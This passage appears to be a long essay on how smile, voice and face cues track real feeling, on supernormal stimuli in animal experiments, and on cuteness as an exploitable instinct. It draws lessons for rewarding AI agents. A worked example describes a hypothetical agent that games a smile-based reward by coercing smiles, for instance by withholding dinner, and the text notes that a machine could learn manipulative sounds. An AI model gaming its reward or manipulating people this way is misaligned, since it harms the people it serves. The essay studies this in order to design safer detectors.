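People are not very good at telling genuine smiles from posed ones. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* reports estimates of their accuracy from about 55 to 70 per cent, when guessing would score 50. A Duchenne smile is still somewhat better evidence of real feeling than a smile of the mouth alone, at least among people who have no special reason to fake one. But it is hard to fake only in the sense that a person finds it hard to make with their own face, and a machine can display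 a photograph of one as easily as any other photograph.

### Voice and gaze

A machine can learn about emotion from voices when it can't see a face, but listeners can misjudge the emotion in a voice too. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on other people's judgements of emotion in podcast recordings, then tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

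One audio model's ratings of how excited or calm speakers were agreed with outside listeners' ratings at 0.48, but with the speakers' own reports at only 0.03. It was trained only to recognize how excited people sound to others. The listeners' ratings were no closer to the speakers' reports than the model's were. Models did better at rating how pleasant the feeling was, with most scoring around 0.3.

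The agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers were talking about something that mattered to them. For these statements, models that used the words did better than the audio model. This is encouraging for using machines to track feelings from what people say about their lives, but a language model decided which statements were personally significant, so human judges would need to confirm the pattern.

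Gaze mainly helps to show what a feeling is about and whom an expression is for, which matters if people smile mostly at other people. Gaze can also mislead. In the Dutch study, the distinctive sign of interest was a turn of the head, possibly because people look away when they need to think. A detector that classified averted eyes as boredom would therefore score an interesting conversation too low. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the psychologists Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They argue that emotional signals also involve gaze, voice, posture and touch, which is a reason to combine these with facial expressions.

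### Labelling a face and reading a feeling

Software is good at naming posed expressions. *Overconfident, but angry at least* cites a test in which FaceReader, a commercial program, correctly labelled 88 per cent of the expressions in two sets of pictures, against 85 per cent for people. But posed faces are unusually easy to read, because people who pose an emotion come much closer to the textbook expression than people who feel it. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) reports that over 75 per cent of spontaneous expressions do not match the textbook pattern. Software typically classifies 50 to 70 per cent of spontaneous expressions correctly, and people 15 to 65 per cent.

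Tcherkassof and Dupré tested Affdex, another commercial program, against what people said they felt. Hidden cameras filmed 358 people who thought they were taking part in a study of visual ergonomics. Some watched videos chosen to stir emotions, and others did computer tasks, such as testing faulty software. Afterwards they rated their own feelings. The researchers then had 1,383 students label 232 of the recordings and ran the same recordings through Affdex.

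The students chose the person's strongest reported emotion in 43 per cent of cases, and Affdex did so in 30 per cent. Half the people in this comparison had reported happiness most strongly, so answering "happiness" every time would have scored 50 per cent.

| | Students | Affdex |
|---|---|---|
| Happy people who got the label "happy" | 49% | 44% |
| Other people who got the label "happy" | 22% | 27% |
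| Probability that someone with this label was happy | 69% | 62% |
| Sad people who got the label "sad" | 1 of 12 | 2 of 13 |
| Angry people who got the label "angry" | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Without looking at a face, the chance that a given person was happy was 50 per cent. When Affdex labelled someone happy, the chance rose to only 62 per cent. The comparison left out many participants because they rated two or more emotions equally highly, and some emotions had very few cases. Still, the errors are worrying for a social reward, since Affdex labelled four of the six frightened people as happy. Hibbard's later design gave more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, but unhappiness seems to be the feeling a face-reading program is most likely to miss.

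Affdex is old by current standards, and general-purpose AI models can also use the situation and what people say. But recent tests of these models on faces mostly measure how well they label expressions. The benchmark in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can identify the most prominent expression in an image, and *Chehre* (2026) instructs models to classify only the visible expression. A perfect score on either would show that a model names expressions as people do, but not that it can tell what the person felt. Even a model that reads faces better can't detect a feeling from a face that shows no trace of it.

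### When an agent acts on the signal

All these figures describe people whom nobody was trying to make smile. A worked example with invented numbers shows why that matters.

Suppose half of a group is happy, so h = 0.5. Happy people smile 50 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. At any moment, the share of people smiling is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30,

and the probability that someone who is smiling is happy is

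0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83.

A designer might well find this good enough and reward an agent in proportion to the share of people smiling.

The agent could help people until 80 per cent of them were happy. Happy people would contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to the smile rate and the others 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, for a total of 0.42. Or it could make everyone smile 90 per cent of the time whatever they felt, perhaps by withholding dinner from anyone who didn't smile.

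| What the agent does | Share of people who are happy | Share smiling (the reward) | Probability that a smiler is happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Helps people | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Makes everyone smile | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Making everyone smile triples the agent's reward without making anyone happier. A smile is then no longer evidence of how a person feels, because happy and unhappy people smile equally often, and the probability that a smiling person is happy falls to the base rate of 0.50. Helping people earns the agent less than half as much reward as making everyone smile. Even if the agent made everyone happy, the smile rate would reach only 0.50.

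The smile detector works perfectly throughout this example. The figure of 0.83 was also correct when the designer measured it, but people were then smiling mostly because they were happy, and the agent gave them another reason to smile. Accuracy measured on natural behaviour no longer holds once an agent acts on the signal.

Counting only Duchenne smiles would not necessarily help. Suppose the smile rates are the same as before and only 20 per cent of people can produce a Duchenne smile at will, as Frank and Ekman guessed. If the agent gets those people to smile 90 per cent of the time while everyone else still smiles 30 per cent of the time, the overall smile rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, the same as if it had made 80 per cent of the group happy. If 60 per cent can do it, as in the later experiment, the rate is 0.66.

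A much better cue narrows the gap. Suppose happy people smile 95 per cent of the time and others 1 per cent, so a smiler is happy with probability 0.99. Helping until 80 per cent are happy now earns 0.76, against 0.90 for making everyone smile. The agent still does better by faking, but by much less, and it might choose to help if helping were easier. The designer cannot predict that choice from the cue's accuracy alone, because it also depends on how hard it is for the agent to produce a smile without the happiness.

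## What animal experiments show about beating a cue detector

An agent can fake happiness if its detector responds to something that is easier to produce than a happy person. Tests on ordinary faces will not reveal these false triggers, because ordinary faces don't include them. Ethologists have studied the same problem in animals since the 1930s. They show an animal objects it would never meet in nature and record which ones it responds to more strongly than the natural stimulus. Their methods would work on a smile detector with few changes.

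### Taking a cue apart

A typical experiment has four steps.

1. List the features of the natural cue. For a gull's bill, these include its colour, length and thickness, the patch near the tip, the head behind it and the way it moves.
2. Make a set of dummies that differ from one another in only one feature.
3. Show each dummy to inexperienced animals for a fixed time and count their responses.
4. Exaggerate the features that made a difference, and compare the result with the real thing.

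Changing one feature at a time matters because one cue can make up for the lack of another. Male grayling butterflies respond best to a model female that is dark, close and fluttering. Tinbergen explained in his 1948 review that painting a white, gliding model dark strengthens the response just as much as making it flutter. The strength of the response depends on the sum of the different cues' effects. Tinbergen called this *heterogeneous summation*.

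An animal may therefore respond to a dummy that lacks an important feature, because the other features make up for it. Tinbergen's solution was to compare two dummies that differ only in that feature. The animals tested should not be too motivated, since a very eager animal will accept almost anything. The experimenter then compares the better dummy with a live animal. If the live animal draws more responses, the dummy still lacks something.

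Summation also makes an animal easier to fool, because a fake can be poor in most respects if it has enough of one feature. A robin defending its territory attacks a tuft of red feathers but ignores a stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Male sticklebacks court a crude dummy with a swollen belly more intensely than a dead female with a normal belly.

### The red patch

In the 1930s the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed herring gull chicks two stuffed heads, one with the natural red patch on its bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow. According to Tinbergen, two chicks from an incubator pecked 115 times at the head with the red patch and 32 times at the one with the yellow patch. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the red-patched head and 26 times at the other.

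In 1947, Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of several colours to test whether the colour itself mattered. In the data he first published, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though people often cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer red.

Tinbergen later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red-patched head more often than any of the others and the chicks had apparently lost interest in it. According to a *Nature* news story by John Whitfield, which Talpa quotes in *The red spot*, Tinbergen worked out a correction from a separate test of red against black, but his later accounts did not mention the correction. Machteld, a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen left his original data sheets and models behind when he moved to Oxford. They eventually reached ten Cate, who traced how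 each retelling had moved further from the data.

Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the original heads. When they showed the red-patched head more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, it did not rank first. When they showed all the heads equally often, it ranked first, and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's corrected result was about right, although he had described an experiment he never carried out.

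Better evidence for red comes from another species. Collias and Collias (1957), in *The Response of Chicks of the Franklin's Gull to Parental Bill-Color*, gave incubator-hatched chicks a choice between two heads. Nobody touched the heads, and a flashing lamp behind the bills took the place of movement. Seventeen chicks pecked a red bill 3,150 times and a green one 633 times, and eighteen others pecked red 1,076 times and white 143 times. The white bill let through about twice as much light as the red one, and the red about twice as much as the green, so the chicks were not just choosing the brighter or dimmer bill.

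Brightness can still change the result. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson let chicks approach one of two lit panels. Red was about equally attractive at every brightness tested. In one experiment, chicks chose green in 31 per cent of trials at its brightest setting, 6 per cent at the second-brightest, and 31 and 25 per cent at the two dimmest. An experimenter who tested green only at the second-brightest setting would have concluded that chicks avoid it almost completely.

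Textbooks can also overstate what the red spot does. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* describes the spot as necessary for pecking, but Goethe's chicks pecked dozens of times at a head without one. Ross-Smith found no significant difference in chicks' responses to a lesser black-backed gull's head with the spot and one without it, though she tested only nine chicks.

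### The striped rod

Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that herring gull chicks pecked more at the striped red rod than at a realistic head, but they did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith did, using lesser black-backed gulls on Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. Thirty-one incubator-hatched chicks, about a day old on average, averaged 21.7 pecks at the rod in 30 seconds and 17.1 at a flat card head. The figures were 20.9 and 10.4 in a second experiment, and 22.0 and 20.1 in a third, where the difference could be due to chance. The card head was a fair substitute for a parent's head, because chicks in another test pecked it about as often as a real gull's head.

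Ross-Smith also measured how much each feature of the rod contributes. With one group of 22 chicks, she added a single feature to the card head. With another 22, she gave the head all but one of the four features.

| Feature | Pecks in 30 seconds when added alone | Pecks in 30 seconds when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
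| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| *Plain card head, for comparison* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Striped rod, for comparison* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

Stripes matter most by either measure, followed by red. In the first group, the four separate gains over the plain head add up to about 11 pecks, very close to the rod's gain of 10.5. Summation therefore holds well outside the natural range, at least up to a point. In the second group, heads with three features often drew nearly as many pecks as the rod, probably because the chicks were already pecking close to their maximum.

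No gull has white stripes on its bill, so no chick could have seen the rod's strongest feature on a parent. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns* (Quine and Cullen, 1964) reports a similar case. Arctic terns have plain red bills, but their chicks pecked a red bill with a black tip more than a plain red one.

Researchers are still unsure why the rod works so well. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembles the bill as a chick crouching under its parent would see it. Ross-Smith made a model of the bill seen from below, and it drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the side view. She thinks the rod may instead look like food, since young chicks eat reddish, segmented worms. As evidence, she cites an experiment in which ring-billed gull chicks called while pecking at realistic heads but were nearly silent while pecking at rods. She could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the nervous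 system.

If the rod looks like food, it draws pecks by triggering a second detector that controls the same movement, not by acting as an exaggerated bill. A designer who finds an image with an unusually high smile score faces the same question, because the image might show a very broad smile or something unrelated that affects another part of the program.

### How quickly experience changes the response

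The same plain card head drew 10.4 pecks from one group of chicks and 20.1 from the other. Most of the other models the second group saw had at least three features of the rod. Ross-Smith suggests that these very attractive models raised the chicks' general level of pecking. The chicks were only about a day old, and the whole series had six models.

Repetition can also weaken the response, as it did with Tinbergen's red-patched head. In Ross-Smith's comparison of the rod with the two views of the bill, chicks pecked a model significantly fewer times when they saw it third than when they saw it first. Chicks that had spent time with their parents also became more selective. Among chicks from nests, the heavier ones, which were probably older, pecked more at real heads and less at flat card heads than the lighter ones did. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that larger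 spots within the natural range draw more pecks, and that chicks reared by mothers with large spots peck more.

Ross-Smith found that chicks pecked 22.3 times at heads whose red spot reflected more ultraviolet light than usual, 22.3 times at heads whose spot reflected less, and 16.6 times at an unaltered head. This difference may have come from the particular heads she used rather than from a preference for anything unusual, because she had only three real heads and the effect appeared on the first day of testing but not on the second.

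### Eggs and butterflies

The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his colleagues studied what a herring gull accepts as an egg. They placed two model eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the gull rolled in first. Gulls often favour one side of the nest, so the researchers put the less attractive egg on the favoured side and increased its size until the gull chose it. This let them compare the effects of size, colour and speckling on a single scale. Gulls preferred eggs larger than their own, green eggs to brown ones, and speckled eggs to plain ones.

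An earlier study had missed the effect of colour. In 1937, Tinbergen and a colleague found that blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well at getting herring gulls to sit. Only red was different, because gulls throw red objects out of the nest. A gull with a red egg repeatedly began to sit down, then got up and pecked at it. Giving an animal a choice between two objects can reveal a preference that does not show when it can only accept or reject one.

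Males of the silver-washed fritillary, an orange butterfly, chase passing females, whose wings flash as they fly. In the 1950s, Dietrich Magnus built a device that could flash the same pattern at any speed. Males responded more strongly as the flashes sped up, well beyond the speed of any female's wingbeat, until the flashes were almost too fast for their eyes to separate.

Gull chicks' preference for thin rods has a peak. They gave 13.3 pecks to a rod 1 millimetre across, 18.6 to rods of 3 and 4.5 millimetres, and 15.7 to a rod of 12 millimetres. The only limit Magnus found on the fritillary's preference was the butterfly's eye. A detector without a peak is much easier to exploit, because anyone who knows which way to change the cue can keep changing it in that direction.

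Some of the best-known examples of supernormal stimuli have much less evidence behind them. Australian jewel beetles became famous for trying to mate with brown beer bottles. The original report, by Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz in 1983, was a short field note with a small test in which six beetles mounted bottles left on the ground. Nobody offered the males a choice between a bottle and a live female, so the test shows only that they accept bottles, not that they prefer them. A widely reprinted picture shows an oystercatcher trying to sit on a giant egg, but one picture cannot show how often the bird would make that choice. Even the cuckoo chick, often described as irresistible to its foster parents, is a disputed case.

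Another famous example probably came from the same mistake as the red patch. Lorenz and Tinbergen pulled a cardboard bird over turkey chicks. The chicks fled or crouched when it moved short end first, which made it look like a hawk, but showed little interest when it moved long end first and looked like a goose. Wolfgang Schleidt later found that turkeys learn to ignore whichever shape they see often and that the rare one alarms them. The original birds had probably seen many more geese than hawks.

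### Why detectors respond outside the natural range

Natural selection cannot correct a chick's response to striped rods if no chick ever meets one. This explains why a detector may be wrong outside its natural range, but not why it should respond too strongly. It could just as easily respond too weakly, and it does to most strange objects. Supernormal stimuli turn up partly because experimenters try many dummies and remember the ones that work best. As an invented example, suppose a cue has ten independent features, and slightly exaggerating each one has an even chance of strengthening the response. The probability that none of them will is 1/2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so anyone who tests all ten will almost certainly find a supernormal stimulus.

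Errors also have unequal costs. Say that a successful peck gains a chick 20 units of food and a wasted one costs 1 unit of energy (these values are invented too). If p is the probability that an object is a bill, pecking pays on average when

20p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A chick that pecks at almost anything reddish is then doing the right thing, even though it makes many false positives.

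Unequal costs explain why an animal accepts poor imitations, but a supernormal stimulus must do better than the original. This can happen when most of the things an animal might confuse with its target lie on one side of it. Suppose that targets have an average size of 10 and everything else has an average size of 8, with the same bell-shaped spread of 2 around each. An object of size x is then

exp((x − 9)/2)

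times as likely to come from the targets as from the rest. The ratio is about 1.6 for an ordinary target of size 10 and about 12 for an object of size 14. A perfect statistician with these beliefs would be more confident about the oversized object than about a typical target. The beliefs go wrong when somebody starts making objects of size 14, which no experience of natural ones would have revealed.

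### Peak shift

Animals can acquire a similar bias by learning. In 1959 Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a key for food when it glowed at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not when it glowed at a slightly longer one. When he tested them on other colours, they pecked most at about 540 nanometres, which had never been rewarded. Pigeons trained only on the rewarded colour pecked most at 550. Psychologists call this *peak shift*, because learning to tell two stimuli apart moves the strongest response away from the unrewarded one.

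The usual explanation is that each lesson spreads to similar stimuli. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus, and the lack of reward creates a tendency not to respond that is strongest at the unrewarded one. The animal's response is the difference between them. For a rewarded size of 10 and an unrewarded size of 8, an invented example is

R(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8) − 0.8 exp(−(x − 8)²/8).

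| Size x | Tendency to respond | Tendency not to respond | Response R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| 10 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10.9 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response is strongest near size 10.9, where it is about 21 per cent higher than at the rewarded size of 10. At 10, the tendency to respond is at its peak and so changes little with size, while the tendency not to respond is still falling steeply. A slight increase in size therefore weakens the tendency not to respond much more than the tendency to respond. Beyond 10.9, the tendency to respond falls faster, so even larger objects produce a weaker response.

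The shift grows as the two stimuli become more alike. If the unrewarded size is 4, the peak moves only to about 10.05. If it is 9, the peak moves to about 11.1, where the response is 36 per cent higher than at 10. Polite half-smiles are useful examples of what a smile detector should not reward, but training it to reject them may also make it give its highest scores to grins wider than anyone's.

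Peak shift cannot explain everything in the gull experiments. A chick straight from an incubator has not learned to tell anything apart, so its preference for white stripes cannot come from experience. Ross-Smith suggests treating inborn and learned biases as two ends of a continuum. She notes that peak shift can only exaggerate a feature that is already there, whereas an inborn bias can also favour a new one.

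### Preferences that nobody selected for

In 1993 the biologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used simulations to show how an inborn bias could arise. They built small neural networks that received a simple image and produced a number for the strength of the response. They made random changes to the connections and kept the networks that best distinguished images of their own species from other images. Some new images then drew a stronger response from the successful networks than the image they had evolved to recognise, even though the selection had not rewarded that preference.

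Enquist and Arak also let the images evolve. Images that drew a stronger response from the networks left more copies, so the features that happened to strengthen the response became exaggerated. A signal can therefore evolve to exploit a detector without any intent.

A detector with one input is enough to show the basic effect. Suppose it has to accept tails of length 5 and reject tails of length 2, and selection produces this rule for a tail of length L (with invented numbers):

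response = 1 / (1 + exp(7 − 2L)).

The response is 0.05 at length 2 and 0.95 at length 5, which solves the problem well. At length 8 it is 0.9999. Selection required only that length 5 score higher than length 2, and the simplest rule that does this scores every longer length higher still.

In 1995 Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected that biologists were relying too heavily on simple network models of this kind. A real animal has a far larger nervous system and encounters far more things, each of which gives selection a chance to remove a harmful preference. A network exposed to only a few images will therefore have more odd preferences than an animal would. The simulations also leave out most of the disadvantages of responding to the wrong thing. And they show only that a bias *can* arise by accident, while some real biases have other sources. Several fish species whose females prefer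 red males, for example, may have first evolved a liking for red because it helped them find food.

These are good reasons not to assume that every exaggerated ornament arose as it did in the simulations. They apply less to a machine, because a designer's detector really is a neural network that learned from a limited set of examples. Much larger networks have the same problem, as shown by the face classifier that gives its highest score to a nightmarish pattern. More examples will remove some of the unwanted responses, but there will always be pictures that neither training nor selection has covered.

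### Testing a smile detector like a gull

A designer can start by varying one feature of a smile at a time, such as the curve of the mouth, the wrinkles around the eyes or the amount of tooth showing, and taking each well past what a human face can do. If the detector's score peaks within the human range and then falls, that feature is fairly safe by itself. If the score is still rising at the edge of that range, the detector resembles the male fritillary, and the designer should keep exaggerating the feature until the score stops rising.

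Features also need testing in combination, since their effects can add up. Six features with five settings each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which is far too many to test on a colony of gull chicks, but a program can test them all in a few minutes. Ross-Smith's two series are a good model for interpreting the results. Adding one feature at a time shows what effect each has alone, and removing one at a time shows which are not needed to trigger the detector.

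A program with fixed settings does not get tired or excited as a chick does, so the order of the tests makes no difference. If the detector keeps learning, as in Hibbard's later design, earlier tests could affect later scores and repeat the problem with the red patch. The designer can prevent this by saving a copy before testing and starting each test from that copy. Making several versions of every dummy, as Ross-Smith did for most of her models, also helps ensure that a high score is not due to a chance feature of one picture.

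Tinbergen's final comparison, between the best dummy and the live animal, was meant to show when a dummy was as good as the real thing, but a fake can do harm long before that. In the invented example of the household robot, a photograph that scored only two-thirds as much as a real smile would not be supernormal, but it would still earn the robot far more reward than tidying. The designer should therefore record the easiest fake to produce that triggers the detector, as well as the stimulus that scores highest. Both results will make the detector look harder to fool than it is, because they cover only the dummies that somebody thought of trying.

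## Cuteness and the exploitation of the instinct to care

Few gull chicks encounter a striped rod, but people live among animals and products that are more successful the more they resemble babies. People feed the pets and buy the toys that they want to look after. The features that trigger human care have therefore had many chances to spread through breeding, learning, sales or deliberate design.

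### What makes a baby look cute

In 1943 Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain physical features of small children, which he called the *Kindchenschema*, or *baby schema*, make adults feel tenderness and want to care for them. In *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, Kawaguchi and Waller translate his original list as a large head, a domed forehead that dominates the face, large eyes below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft elastic skin and chubby cheeks. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. Modern definitions usually include a small nose and mouth, which he drew but did not list. Most experiments test only features of the head and face.

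Lorenz thought a child was cute only in proportion to the number and effectiveness of these features, much as Tinbergen thought the separate cues of a model butterfly add up. The features give some information about whether a young animal needs care, even in species that have no use for human help. *Why do we think infant animals are so cute?* (2015) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Kruger showed people pictures of newly hatched birds and reptiles from four species that need parental care and four that do not. People found the dependent hatchlings cuter and more helpless, and were more likely to want to hold or adopt them.

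Early experiments on cuteness mostly used line drawings. In 2009 Glocker, Langleben and colleagues used photographs of real infants instead, in *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*. They measured 40 faces to find the average and normal spread of six features: face width, forehead height, eye width, nose length, nose width and mouth width. They made two altered versions of each of 17 infants' photographs. One had a rounder face, higher forehead, bigger eyes, and smaller nose and mouth, while the other had the opposite changes. With the unaltered photographs, this gave 51 pictures.

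The researchers recruited 122 students and analysed the answers of 106, after excluding people who reported psychiatric medication or substance abuse and a few who skipped too many pictures. Each picture appeared for four seconds. One group of 62 rated how cute the infant was, and the other 44 rated how much they would like to take care of it. Both groups gave the highest ratings to the infants with exaggerated baby features and the lowest to those with reduced ones. Men and women agreed about cuteness, but women wanted to care for the exaggerated infants more than for the unaltered ones, whereas men showed no significant difference between the two.

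The exaggerated faces can reasonably count as supernormal stimuli, although the researchers kept each feature within two standard deviations of the average. Real infants tend to have some features that make them look cuter and others that make them look less cute, such as large eyes and a wide nose. When the researchers averaged the six features into one score, the unaltered faces had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while the exaggerated faces averaged 1.0, more than three standard deviations higher. A designer who checks a detector one feature at a time could easily miss such a fake.

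The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about care. The students knew they would see several versions of each infant, which may have encouraged them to look for differences, and saying that one would like to look after a baby takes no effort. Caroline Keating and colleagues found some evidence from behaviour in a 2003 experiment with lost résumés, in which strangers gave more help to adults whose photographs had enlarged eyes and lips.

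### What remains unproven

Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, showed the same 51 pictures to 16 childless women in a brain scanner. Infants with exaggerated baby features produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward, than unaltered infants or those with reduced baby features. The latter two did not differ significantly. If the finding holds generally, baby features activate the brain's reward system as well as signalling that an infant is present, so people have a reason to seek out these features for their own sake.

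Later results are mixed. Two studies by another group found that the brain responded no differently to more and less babyish faces, possibly because they tested mothers. *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces* (Bos, Spencer and Montoya, 2018) found that infant faces activated several reward-related regions in 23 childless women, and that this activity was related to how much the women said they wanted to provide care. The researchers had expected oxytocin, a hormone that plays a part in maternal behaviour, to strengthen the response, but a nasal spray of it weakened the response in some of these regions.

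Part of the confusion comes from the term "baby schema", which Kawaguchi and Waller point out is used in two ways. Some researchers use it for any picture of an infant, while others use it for the degree to which a face of any age has certain features, such as large eyes or a high forehead. An experiment showing that infant faces catch people's attention supports an effect of baby schema in the first sense, but it does not show that these features are the reason. Several studies have found that eye size alone is only weakly related to cuteness.

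Cute features are not always infant features. In one set of measurements, the width of an eye was 19 per cent of the width of the face in human infants and 17 per cent in adults. It was 15 per cent in kittens and 16 per cent in adult cats, and 12 per cent in both puppies and adult dogs. Enlarging a kitten's eyes therefore makes it less kitten-like by this measure, yet children aged three to six look longer at cats and dogs whose faces have exaggerated human baby features.

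It is also uncertain how much of the response is inborn. Infants aged three and a half and six months looked longer at adult faces than at infant faces. One study found that children aged seven to ten already preferred infants to adults, but another found that the preference appeared only at 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys. Kawaguchi and Waller know of no study that tests whether young animals with the features people find cute get more care from their own species. Chimpanzees seem to judge age more by the colour of a face than by its shape.

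### Dogs

Dogs make puppy dog eyes with a small muscle that raises the inner end of the eyebrow. The movement makes their eyes look larger and resembles the way people's eyebrows move when they are sad, and either effect could appeal to human carers.

Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, filmed dogs in British shelters for two minutes each while a stranger stood in front of the kennel. They then compared each dog's behaviour with the number of days it waited for a home. Among the 27 dogs they analysed, those that raised their eyebrows more left sooner. The curve that best fitted the data was

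days = 114.12 × (number of eyebrow raises)^(−0.515),

which predicts a stay of about 50 days for a dog that raises its eyebrows five times, 35 days for ten times and 28 days for fifteen. Each doubling cuts the wait by 30 per cent, so further raises save fewer and fewer days. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer, although people usually take wagging as a sign of friendliness.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The researchers tested twelve characteristics and acknowledged that none of the results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing so many. They also did not control which dogs raised their eyebrows, so those dogs may have been appealing for some other reason.

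Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, looked for signs that domestication had shaped an eyebrow muscle in dogs. They dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves and found a distinct muscle in the dogs but usually only scant fibres or a tendon in the wolves. The one Siberian husky lacked this muscle according to a table in the paper, but a different one according to the text. They also compared films of 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves. The typical dog raised its eyebrows ten times in two minutes and the typical wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. The researchers suggested that people had consciously or unconsciously favoured dogs with expressive eyebrows.

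The films may add little independent evidence, since both studies analysed 27 dogs, mostly bull terriers and similar breeds, apparently from some of the same shelters. The anatomical argument has a larger problem. Heather Smith, an anatomist at Midwestern University, and her colleagues dissected an African wild dog from the Phoenix Zoo. According to Scientific American, its muscles for this expression were similar in size to a domestic dog's. Live Science's *'Puppy eyes' didn't evolve just for humans, study of wild dogs finds* presents this as a refutation of the domestication story, but one animal is weak evidence for that conclusion.

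Better evidence came the same year from *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues, 2024), which examined ten coyotes and found that the species has a well-developed eyebrow muscle. The four coyotes with known ancestry had no significant dog ancestry. If the common ancestor of grey wolves, African wild dogs, coyotes and domestic dogs had the muscle, only the grey wolf needs to have lost it. Otherwise, the other three must each have gained it separately. One loss is a simpler explanation than three gains, so people probably did not breed the muscle into dogs, though they may have preferred dogs that used it more.

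The evidence is mixed on whether dogs raise their eyebrows for people. *Human attention affects facial expressions in domestic dogs* reports that dogs raised their eyebrows more when a person faced them than when she turned her back. Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021), in *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, trained 21 dogs to wait for a reward from an apparatus. The dogs raised their eyebrows more when the apparatus was empty than when a person sat inside it, and only 6 per cent of the raises occurred without an eye movement. The dogs were always tested with the empty apparatus first, which may have affected the comparison, but the result suggests that a dog may raise its eyebrows simply because it is looking around.

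This would not protect people from exploitation. Adopters can find the movement touching even if the dog means nothing by it, just as a chick can respond to a striped rod that means nothing. If human preferences did shape the signal, they did so by determining which dogs got food, shelter and the chance to breed.

### Cats

A cat can appeal to the same instinct by sounding distressed. *The cry embedded within the purr* (McComb, Taylor and colleagues, 2009) compared the purrs of cats seeking food with purrs from other occasions. The food-seeking purrs contained a high-pitched component, similar to a cry or a meow, within the usual low rumble. According to Discover's *Your Cat Controls You With an Un-Ignorable Purr*, the study involved ten owners, who recorded their own cats, and 50 listeners.

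The researchers played the purrs at equal volume, and even people who had never owned a cat judged the food-seeking ones more urgent and less pleasant. They then removed only the high, cry-like component from these purrs, and listeners found the altered versions significantly less urgent. This applies the method of the four-step gull experiment to sound, and it is good evidence that the cry makes the purrs sound urgent.

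The link with babies is more speculative. The researchers think the purr may exploit a general mammalian sensitivity to the sounds of needy young, but their listeners rated how urgent and pleasant the purrs sounded, not whether they wanted to care for an infant, and nobody measured whether the cry got a cat fed sooner. Karen McComb told U.S. News & World Report that individual cats learn to exaggerate the cry because it works on their owners (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2009). Cats produce it only with people they know well, which fits her account, but following kittens as they grew up would be a better test.

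If McComb is right, owners shape the signal by training their cats. An owner who gets up to stop an irritating noise rewards the cat with breakfast, so the cat makes the noise again. The cat doesn't need to know what a baby is or why the sound is hard to ignore. A learning machine could find an effective sound by the same kind of trial and error, and it could try far more sounds on far more people.

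### Teddy bears and cars

Toy designs can evolve because makers copy the ones that sell. In 1985 Robert Hinde and L. A. Barden measured teddy bears from an exhibition and reported that foreheads had grown and snouts had shrunk since the beginning of the twentieth century. Stephen Jay Gould had earlier described a similar change in Mickey Mouse. Both became popular examples of cultural evolution, although they were based on only 15 bears and three drawings of Mickey.

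Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues (2025), in *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?*, repeated the test with photographs of 250 bears from eight manufacturers, made between the 1900s and the 1980s. They registered three predictions before collecting the data. Foreheads grew, and the eyes moved from above the middle of the face to below it, but there was no significant increase in eye size or head roundness. The correlation between a bear's age and the height of its forehead was much weaker than in the original sample, at 0.25 instead of 0.59.

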